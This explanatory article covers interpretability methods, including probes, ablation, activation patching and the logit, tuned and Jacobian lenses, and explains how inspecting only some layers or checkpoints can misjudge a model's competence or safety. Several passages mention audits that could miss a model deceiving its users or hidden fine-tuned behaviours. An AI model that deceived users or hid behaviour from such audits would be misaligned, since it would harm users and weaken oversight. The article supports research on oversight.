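# Misjudging a neural network's competence or safety from partial inspection of its internals

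## What is inside a transformer and how its parts are inspected

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called its weights. Developers design the training procedure that adjusts the weights, but they do not choose what the network learns. To find out, they can give it inputs and check its outputs. Anyone who has the weights can also run the network and record every intermediate number it computes. Interpretability research works from these recordings, and people now use its results to help judge what language models know and whether they are safe to use.

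A large network has too many parts for anyone to examine them all, so an inspector usually looks at only a few, such as one layer, a handful of neurons, or one saved stage of training. The inspector then judges the whole network from these, and that judgment can be wrong even when every recording is accurate.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked one of Anthropic's Claude models for a colour, which required it first to identify a planet as Mars. They then examined its layers with the logit lens, which reads the contents of a middle layer as if they were a finished prediction. Below layer 58, on a scale from 0 to 100, the tool returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Someone who looked only at layer 50 this way would have concluded that the model was making no progress, yet it answered "red". A different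 tool, the Jacobian lens, corrects for changes in how successive layers encode information. It showed "color" in the lower middle of the same network, then "Mars", then "red".

The effect also appears in small public models. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, describes a test in which Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B was given a sentence about the animal that spins webs. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens showed it from layer 21.

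### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. As an example, we will follow the last token, "is", in the prompt "The capital of France is".

The model starts by looking up the token in a table, the embedding, which supplies a vector: a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every token position has its own residual stream, and each layer changes it only by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

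$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the value of the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream's value after the attention heads have added their output. The formula leaves out some rescaling. The last hidden state is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers have added. A middle hidden state is a running total, and later layers can add to it or cancel part of it.

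Attention heads bring in information from other positions. At the position of "is", a head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one. These weights sum to one and are called the head's attention pattern. A head might put most of its weight on "France". The head then takes a weighted mix of vectors computed from those positions, passes the mix through a matrix of its own, and adds the result to the residual stream at "is". The pattern shows which positions the head draws from, but the information it takes from them depends on other matrices, so two heads with identical patterns can add quite different vectors.

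The feed-forward block, or MLP, comes next. It consists of many MLP neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron compares the residual stream with its own set of input weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to the result to get its activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) points out that researchers also use "neuron" for a single dimension of any activation, including the residual stream itself.

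After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, " Paris" gets the highest probability.

All of this describes one fixed set of weights. During training the weights change at every step, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, from time to time. Each checkpoint is a complete model that anyone can run, test and inspect.

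### Reading, removing and swapping

The simplest way to inspect a network is to read its hidden states without changing its computation. Researchers can do this with a probe, which is a small classifier. To test whether a layer encodes the language of a passage, they collect hidden states from Spanish and French texts, label them, and fit a function of the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ that predicts the label from the hidden state $h$. If the probe does well on new passages, the language is decodable from that layer. A flexible probe can also score well by memorising, so Barez and colleagues advise training the same probe on random labels and checking how much of its accuracy remains. Lenses also read hidden states, but they translate them into vocabulary tokens and need no labelled examples. Neither tool shows that the model uses the information, meaning that its output depends on it. A hidden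 state can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and Gurnee and colleagues could read "Spanish" from a model in tasks where overwriting it had no effect. A failed reading also doesn't show that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple or the lens may not fit the layer. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that, on a sentence about the athlete Michael Jordan, the Jacobian lens first surfaced "basketball" at layer 20, while a modified version surfaced it at layer 4.

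Ablation tests use by removal. The researcher switches off a component, or replaces its output with a neutral value such as its average over many inputs, and runs the model again. Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the share of performance that disappears:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance after ablation}}{\text{performance before}}$$

If accuracy drops from 80% to 20%, the score is 0.75. A large drop is evidence that the intact model relied on the component for this task. It is weaker evidence that the component is specialised for the task, since removing it may have damaged much else. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend ablating random components of the same size for comparison and also testing unrelated tasks. A small drop is harder to interpret because the component may be unused, or another part of the network may compensate for its removal.

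Activation patching replaces activations with ones from elsewhere. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from the donor run into the recipient run, and lets the computation continue. The usual measure is the fraction of the difference in output that the copy carries over:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{recipient}}}{M_{\text{donor}} - M_{\text{recipient}}}$$

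$M$ can be any score of the output, such as the probability of a particular answer. A value near 1 means that the copied activations account for most of the difference between the runs, and a value near 0 means that they had little effect. Values outside that range also occur and are harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues used a related but narrower method. In a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, they swapped the part of the hidden state that stood for "spider" with the part that stood for "ant", and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. This is good evidence that the model used the unspoken "spider" to reach its answer.

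A successful patch does not rule out other routes that carry the same information, and its result applies only to the inputs, layers and positions that the researcher chose. Failures are also ambiguous. When Gurnee and colleagues tried similar exchanges on countries, months, animals and number words, the answer followed the exchange in 76 of 192 trials, and the exchanges worked poorly for number words. The failed trials do not show whether the model handles small numbers by another route or represents them in directions other than the ones the researchers exchanged.

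### What a verdict can get wrong

Inspectors may judge a model's competence or its safety. Competence is what the model knows or can do, such as whether it can name the colour of Mars. Safety is whether it will behave acceptably, for instance whether it will deceive the people who rely on it. In either case, an inspector can credit the model with something it lacks or miss something it has.

An inspector who reads "vah" at layer 50 and judges the model incompetent has missed an ability. An inspector can also overestimate competence by training a probe, finding the right answer in a hidden state and concluding that the model knows it, when the model's output doesn't depend on that information. In a safety audit, an inspector may find an internal trace of deception and flag a model that was only processing a story about a swindler. Or the inspector may examine a few layers, find nothing suspicious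 and approve a model that does deceive its users. A false alarm wastes time and perhaps keeps a useful product from being released, while a false approval puts a dangerous model into use.

Errors about competence easily turn into errors about safety. If developers call a model safe because it cannot explain how to make a certain poison, that verdict depends on the claim of inability being correct. Barez and colleagues count verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need internal inspection, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. A model that fails one phrasing of a question may answer another. But partial inspection is worst at establishing absence. Finding one attention head that does a job is enough to show that the network can do it, while checking forty heads that don't reveals little about the rest. The same survey accepts probes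 for early detection and triage, but lists judging a model's safety from probing results among their inappropriate uses.

### Why inspection is nearly always partial

A transformer has many parts to inspect. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a family of open language models for research, with 154 checkpoints of each: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every thousand steps. The model with 6.9 billion parameters has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Each feed-forward block appears to have 16,384 neurons, four times that width, since that size gives exactly the model's count of 6,444,163,072 parameters outside the embeddings.

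| Part of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model | In one checkpoint | In all 154 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 4,928 |
| Attention heads | 1,024 | 157,696 |
| MLP neurons | 524,288 | 80,740,352 |

These parts also behave differently on different text, so the table counts only the places to look, not what an inspector might see there. Ablating the heads one at a time takes 1,024 experiments. If two heads can each compensate for the loss of the other, the researcher has to remove them together, and there are 523,776 pairs.

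This model is small by present standards. The larger of the two models in *Olmo 3* (2025), a more recent open release, has 64 layers with 40 heads each, or 2,560 heads in total.

Researchers therefore examine only a sample of a model's layers or training checkpoints. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) used five of the 33 hidden states (counting the embedding) in a Pythia model of the same shape as the one in the table. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads come to handle ambiguous words, examined all 154 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model but only 20 for each of the others. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of another open model, OLMo-2 7B, spaced at roughly equal ratios between one billion and about four trillion tokens of training text.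 That spacing covers the early stages closely, where a model changes fastest relative to the text it has processed, but leaves around 60% of the training text between the last two checkpoints.

These shortcuts are reasonable, but a sample of checkpoints can miss a change during training. Biderman and colleagues found that in their models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on a task correlated with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data only after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. Someone who had studied only earlier checkpoints would have concluded that the two were unrelated.

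More computing power would not entirely remove the difficulty, because layers, heads and neurons may be the wrong units to count. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that networks do not divide naturally along these lines, because single neurons and single heads each respond to several unrelated things. An inspector can therefore identify one job that a neuron does and miss the others. Barez and colleagues estimate that when researchers find a group of components that seems to produce a behaviour, the group typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. Components outside the group may still handle the unusual cases.

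## Reading a model's prediction at a middle layer

The logit lens returned "vah" and "valea" from a model that was about to answer "red". To see how that can happen, write $F_\ell$ for everything the next layer adds to the residual stream, attention and feed-forward output together:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Applying this repeatedly shows that the last hidden state of a model with $L$ layers is any earlier hidden state plus all the updates that come after it:

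$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)$$

The model normalises $h_L$ and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$ to get its scores. The logit lens does the same thing with the sum set to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The lens shows what the model would output if every later layer added nothing, but later layers always add something. The reading is informative if they mostly strengthen a prediction that is already there. If they also change how the model encodes the prediction, the reading can be nonsense or, worse, a plausible but wrong word.

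### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), testing it on a 48-layer version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with text from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers, the top token was sometimes nonsense. In later layers, it tended to be a word of the right part of speech, then a plausible continuation, and the readings often came close to the final prediction well before the last layer. For example, after "GPT-3, an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and only later the correct "oregressive".

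The readings almost never resembled the input token, even after the first layer. nostalgebraist took this to mean that GPT-2 converts its input into a rough prediction almost immediately and refines it in the remaining layers.

One of the post's examples complicates that account. The prompt contained a sentence about how people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, followed by the start of a second sentence, "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the lens ranked it low until the last few layers. Someone who had stopped at a middle layer would have concluded that the model had missed the repetition. At the position where "plasma" first appeared, however, the word kept a strikingly high rank through the layers, and attention heads may have copied it from there late in the computation. nostalgebraist warned that the lens extracts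 only some of the information in the activations, and in this example the result depended on the token position inspected as well as the layer.

### Where it fails

The logit lens works less well on some models than on GPT-2. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tried it on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers, using an excerpt from the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. They found no interpretable prediction before layer 21, even with a modified lens that keeps the update from the last layer. Someone who used the lens on only the first half of this model would have seen no sign that it could continue the text.

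The lens failed differently on two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, its top token was often the input token itself. This is the reverse of what nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2, so a researcher who had started with BLOOM might have formed the opposite view of how transformers treat their input. The lens's top token may accurately reflect the hidden state, which can still hold the current word, but it isn't a prediction of the next word, and the lens's output doesn't distinguish the two.

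Even readable output can be misleading. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions in a large body of text and compared them with the averages from the model's final layer. If the lens's errors were random, they would tend to cancel out. The researchers measured what remained with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

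$$\text{bias}_\ell = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the average probability that the model gives token $v$, and $q_\ell(v)$ is the average that the lens gives it at layer $\ell$. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits. Each bit is a factor of two, so for the tokens the model favours, the lens's average probability was typically too low by a factor of 16 to 32. For comparison, the same measure gave 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a typical discrepancy of about half a percent, even though the second model is 75 times the size of the first.

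With a bias this large, a word may climb the rankings from layer to layer because the lens underestimates its probability in middle layers and stops doing so near the end. The climb alone therefore doesn't show that the model is becoming more confident in the word.

### Why the same vector can mean different things

Belrose and colleagues identify several properties of transformers that could cause these errors. One is that a layer's updates may not average to zero. If the later layers add roughly the same vector on every input, the rest of the network can come to depend on it, but the logit lens leaves it out.

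Another problem is that a few dimensions of the residual stream can vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two such outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the hidden states from there on. Normalisation rescales the whole vector according to its overall spread, so one enormous entry shrinks the contribution of all the others. A lens will therefore give distorted scores if the hidden state it reads includes an outlier that the final layer doesn't have, or is missing one that it does.

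The remaining cause is representational drift, in which different layers store information along different directions. Belrose and colleagues looked at which dimensions of the hidden state vary together at each layer. Even with the outliers removed, these patterns differed more between layers that were further apart, and they often changed sharply at the final layer.

A model with a two-dimensional residual stream shows what drift does to a reading. Suppose its vocabulary has two words. The first coordinate of the final hidden state is the score for "red", and the second is the score for "blue". Suppose also that the later layers turn every vector a quarter-turn clockwise, sending $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$. They can do this within the residual formula by adding $F(h) = (y - x,\, -x - y)$. Leaving out normalisation, the lens and the model give these results:

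| Correct answer | Middle hidden state | Logit lens reading | Final hidden state | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (0, 2) | red 0, blue 2: "blue" | (2, 0) | "red" |
| blue | (−2, 0) | red −2, blue 0: "blue" | (0, 2) | "blue" |

The model always answers correctly, and its middle hidden states already distinguish the two cases perfectly, so a probe trained on labelled examples would easily separate them. But the lens gives "blue" in both cases. An inspector would wrongly conclude that the middle layer has not yet computed the answer and is biased towards "blue" by default.

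nostalgebraist had raised the same possibility, pointing out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2, and defeat the lens. The post gives two reasons why real models mostly don't. Because each layer adds to its input, leaving the existing vector alone is easy to learn. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both of these make drift slower, but neither prevents it, and after thirty layers the small changes can add up.

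### Fitting a correction

The tuned lens corrects for drift by learning a translation for each layer. Belrose and colleagues multiply the hidden state by a matrix $A_\ell$, add a constant vector $b_\ell$, and then apply the logit lens as before:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix can undo a rotation, and the constant can stand in for the average of the missing updates. In the two-word model the correct matrix is the quarter-turn itself, with a constant of zero, and the lens then gives "red" and "blue" correctly. For a real model, the researchers find $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ by minimising the divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output $p_L$, averaged over a large sample of text:

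$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\;\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p_L \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell))\big)\right]$$

Fitting the translations leaves the model's own weights unchanged. A full set took under an hour to fit on a machine with eight GPUs, and the resulting predictions were much less biased than the logit lens's and closer to the final output in all the model families tested. Belrose and colleagues also found support for the drift explanation. When they applied one layer's translation to another layer of Pythia 12B, it worked worse the less similar the two layers' statistics were (rank correlation −0.78).

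They then tested whether the lens depends on the same information as the model. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. This is good evidence that the lens wasn't relying on information that the model ignores.

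The prediction a tuned lens reports at a middle layer may not yet be present at that layer. Belrose and colleagues argue that the map has no incentive to learn anything the model hasn't learned, because it is trained to match the model's own output and not the correct answer. But that output depends on the later layers, so the map can learn to anticipate what they compute.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raises this objection in a commentary that Anthropic invited on its own lens research. He argues that a fitted map gives the best guess at the final hidden state based on the middle one. That guess includes anything correlated with the middle state, even concepts the model has yet to compute, whereas an inspector usually wants to know what the middle state contains now.

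The Mars prompt is an example. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, on the same 0–100 scale, skipping the intermediate steps that the Jacobian lens had shown. The paper's interpretation is that the tuned lens detects early signs of what kind of word is coming and outputs the most likely word of that kind. It could therefore output "red" from a hidden state that encodes only that a colour comes next. In that case, the tuned lens would show the model's answer at a layer where the model had not yet computed it.

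Swap experiments give some evidence that Anthropic's model has not yet settled on its answer in the middle layers. According to Nanda, swapping the unspoken intermediate concept in those layers changed the model's output considerably more often than swapping the answer itself, which would be odd if the answer were already in place. On some prompts in Nanda's replication with Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the intermediate concept may not always clearly come before the answer.

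The logit lens and the tuned lens tend to err in opposite directions. An inspector using the logit lens may conclude that a layer lacks something it has, while one using the tuned lens may credit the layer with something a later layer supplies.

### When the choice of lens decides the result

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied which words a model's early layers rank highest. They cut Wikipedia passages off at random points, gave them to four open models, and used the tuned lens to record the top token at every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in Wikipedia, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed roughly 80% of those early predictions. The researchers conclude that a language model starts with a statistical guess, a frequent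 word such as "the", and refines it as information about the context arrives.

When they repeated the measurement with the logit lens, the pattern reversed. In the early layers, most predicted tokens were now outside the thousand most common. If they had used only this lens, they might have reported that models start with rare words and move towards common ones.

Gupta and colleagues rightly dismiss the logit lens result. The lens has performed poorly in early layers, and the group of rare tokens contains tens of thousands of words, so a more or less arbitrary reading will usually fall in that group. Whether the tuned lens result describes the model is harder to settle. Suppose a layer's hidden state contained nothing that a linear map could use to predict the output. The map that minimised the training loss would then return the average of the model's final predictions for every input, so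 its top token would always be the same very common word. The results would look much like those that Gupta and colleagues found, but the preference for common words would come from the lens.

Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, which changes nothing. Almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in those layers came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

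Gupta and colleagues checked for bias in the tuned lens. They showed that its average probability for each token matched the final layer's, but a lens that ignored its input would pass that test too. They also argue that a biased training loss would favour common words at every layer, whereas only the early layers show this pattern. But a lens that outputs the average only when it can extract nothing better would produce the same pattern, since later layers give it more information to use. Their most convincing check was to retrain the lens with the influence of "the" on the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most frequent top token in the early layers, which is hard to explain as purely an artefact of training, although the experiment changed the treatment of only one token. The early layers probably do contain little information about the eventual prediction, but it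 is less certain that they predict common words.

The same researchers checked the tuned lens's readings of the middle layers with a test that didn't depend on any lens. The readings suggested that a model answering a multiple-choice question first brings the permitted answers to the top of its ranking and only later chooses between them. The researchers ran a model on a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and patched its hidden state into a run on a question with the answers A to D. When they patched an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter, but when they patched a layer past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative". The lens had predicted the depth of this switch well in three of the four models, but not in Llama 3 8B, where words such as "neutral", which was not a permitted answer, stayed among the top tokens.

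The choice of lens can also change the sign of a statistic. Belrose and colleagues tested whether examples that a model learns later in training also take more layers to settle. They recorded the training step after which Pythia 12B's answer to each question stopped changing, and the layer after which the lens's top prediction stopped changing. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. Examples learned later therefore tended to need more layers according to the tuned lens, but fewer according to the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of eleven tasks, but on a test of logical entailment it gave 0.156 and the logit lens gave 0.347.

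Some results are less sensitive to the choice of lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain the behaviour of closed ones, replaced its logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts and found no evidence of a significant effect. The check was exploratory and used a single random seed. Trying a second lens is still an easy precaution, and a conclusion that holds under both is more likely to reflect the model rather than a quirk of the lens.

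### Measuring effects instead of fitting predictions

Anthropic published the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It also multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, but it obtains the matrix by measuring how changes in a middle layer affect later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects: each entry gives the change in one dimension of the final hidden state per small change in one dimension of the middle one. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables:

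$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position where the change is made and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. The average runs over all such pairs and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The lens then gives

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

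If $J_\ell$ is set to the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens. In the two-word model, $J_\ell$ is the quarter-turn, so the Jacobian lens and the tuned lens agree. They differ when later layers do more than rotate.

The averaging is meant to separate what a hidden state generally makes the model likely to say from what it leads to in one prompt. In a question about the colour of a planet, strengthening the "Mars" signal may make "red" more likely. Over a thousand unrelated prompts, its most consistent effect should be to make the model more likely to say "Mars", immediately or later in the text. Nanda adds that a Jacobian measures the effect of a very small change, so it leaves out most of the further processing that a strong "Mars" signal would set off.

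Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, including the multi-step questions, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall. It recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break, as expected of a method that reports the next token. The researchers also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept on multi-step questions, and removing the Jacobian lens's direction disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the others'.

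The lens's inventors obtained these results on their own prompts. Nanda's commentary reports that some of the wider findings were independently replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens fitted on only 25 prompts.

### What the Jacobian lens leaves out

In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens's readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers hold nothing that the model could put into words or hold it in a form that a single averaged matrix can't translate. They also replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the hidden state varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, where the lens's readings become coherent, it switched sharply to one country or the other. This measurement didn't use the lens, so something in the model does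 change at that depth, but that doesn't show that the earlier layers are empty. The modified lens surfaced "basketball" sixteen layers earlier than the Jacobian lens, which suggests that at least some of the uninterpretable readings are due to the method.

The content of the readings also changes in the last layers. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" over a range of layers. In the last few layers it showed "edly", the fragment the model was about to write. An inspector who read only those layers would have seen the copying but no sign of citrus fruits. Anthropic has used readings from the middle layers to look for unspoken reasoning in alignment tests, and those tests depend on reading the right layers.

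The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. If a model uses "photosynthesis" as an intermediate step without outputting it, the lens may show only "phot", which a reader could easily overlook. Gurnee and colleagues also tried to rebuild hidden states from the lens's word directions, using about as many as are active at once. These directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation beyond what random directions achieved, so the lens misses most of what a hidden state contains. If a developer tries to remove a fact from a model and the lens then doesn't show it, the developer has learned little about whether the removal worked.

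The averaging also affects what the lens can show. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that, in several open models, the lens favours directions that grow through the layers and have consistent effects across later positions and contexts. The lens therefore suits content that changes slowly, such as a passage's topic. A signal that matters for one token, or that has opposite effects in different contexts, will partly cancel out in the average. Instead of using a single average, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden behaviours added by fine-tuning, sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with separate weights.

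### A test that the Jacobian lens lost

A user of an online research forum compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The test used 60 prompts not used in fitting and measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The Jacobian lens ranked it lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers compared. In the early layers, the Jacobian lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens ranked the token higher at one of 23 layers, by one place.

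The forum test measures how well a lens predicts the next token, which the Jacobian lens isn't meant to do. Gurnee and colleagues report that on Claude, too, it was the worst of the three lenses at this. On their account, a lens that shows "Mars" when the model is about to say "red" is working properly, but it fails the forum test. The logit lens was also first shown to work on GPT-2, so there was less drift to correct. And small models may do less of the multi-step reasoning that the Jacobian lens is designed to expose.

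Some of the results are harder to dismiss. The forum user also scored both lenses on the tokens one to five places further ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have an advantage because it averages over later positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it did worse at every distance. The first fit used only 30 sequences, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but refitting with 150 barely changed the outcome. A shortage of data is also a weak explanation because, on Claude, ten prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two at finding intermediate concepts.

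The details of the fit mattered more than its size. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, though it still lost every comparison. Anthropic had tried a similar exclusion on Claude and seen no meaningful gain. A fitting choice that makes little difference on one model can evidently matter a lot on another, so an auditor who uses a lens on a new model needs to test it on that model with questions whose intermediate steps are known.

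The forum user found that one version of the Jacobian lens, with all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries set to zero, beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of the same nine generic filler tokens. Commas and spaces are so common that a lens can rank the next token fairly well by always favouring them, whatever the hidden state contains.

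## Probes for knowledge the model does not state

A lens can show only what a hidden state makes a model likely to say, while a probe can be trained with labels to detect other information. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, used both tools on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while it steered an agent through a grid of walls and empty squares. They cut off the model's written reasoning at various points, forced it to choose one of four moves, and tried to predict the choice from the hidden state at that point. At layer 15, the Jacobian lens scored 26.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. A linear probe at the same layer scored 80% at the most favourable points in the text.

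Some researchers conclude from probes that language models contain knowledge that never appears in their answers. If so, anyone who tests only a model's answers will underestimate its competence, and a safety auditor could miss dangerous knowledge. But a probe can also succeed because of its own training, or because of clues in the text that the model never uses.

### Ranking answers from outside and inside

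One wrong answer is weak evidence of ignorance, since the model might have answered correctly on another attempt. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge by how well a model ranks many possible answers. Let $A$ be the set of correct answers to a question $q$, including different wordings, and let $W$ be the set of plausible wrong ones. For any method $S$ that uses the model to score an answer, the model's knowledge is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

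$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big]$$

The researchers compare two kinds of scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output. They tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when given the question and answer. Their internal method is a linear probe applied to a hidden state after the model has processed the question and answer. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal method ranks answers better than every external one by a statistically significant margin.

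They illustrate this by asking Google's Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
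| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The definition depends only on the order of the scores in each pair, and the probe gets all eight pairs right. But it gives even "Volvo Buses" a score below one half, so with the usual cutoff of 0.5 it would label all six answers wrong.

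A probe could also get this order right without any information about buses. Both correct answers contain "Volvo", a word from the question, and none of the wrong ones do. The researchers removed questions that contain the full correct answer, but that filter doesn't remove questions that contain only part of it.

### The size of the gap

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from each model, added the correct one if it was missing, and used a larger language model to judge which answers were right. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, filtered to exclude facts that appeared in the test.

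The probe ranked answers better than every external method for all three models and all four topics. On average, it scored 40% higher than the best external method, equivalent to raising a score from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. For 9% of all questions, the model never generated the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one when it was added to the sampled answers. The researchers describe these as facts that the model knows perfectly but practically never generates.

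How much knowledge counts as hidden depends on which external methods the researchers try. Asking the model whether an answer was correct worked better than either measure of generation probability in every setting, and this explains Llama's small gap. If the researchers had measured only what the models generate, Llama's hidden knowledge would have appeared much larger. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the model was given a short instruction and no examples. A better way of asking might reveal some of the knowledge that now counts as hidden.

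### An error that the model does not mention

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) looked for unstated knowledge of mistakes. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for instance by computing 3 + 3 instead of 3 × 3. They then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to distinguish the altered conversations from the originals.

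They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, "detection" is the AUROC for telling altered conversations from originals. "Failure prediction" uses the same probe and layer, but only on altered conversations, to tell which errors changed the final answer from right to wrong.

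| Model | Best layer | Detection | Failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 of 28 | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 32 | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22 of 36 | 0.994 | 0.51 |
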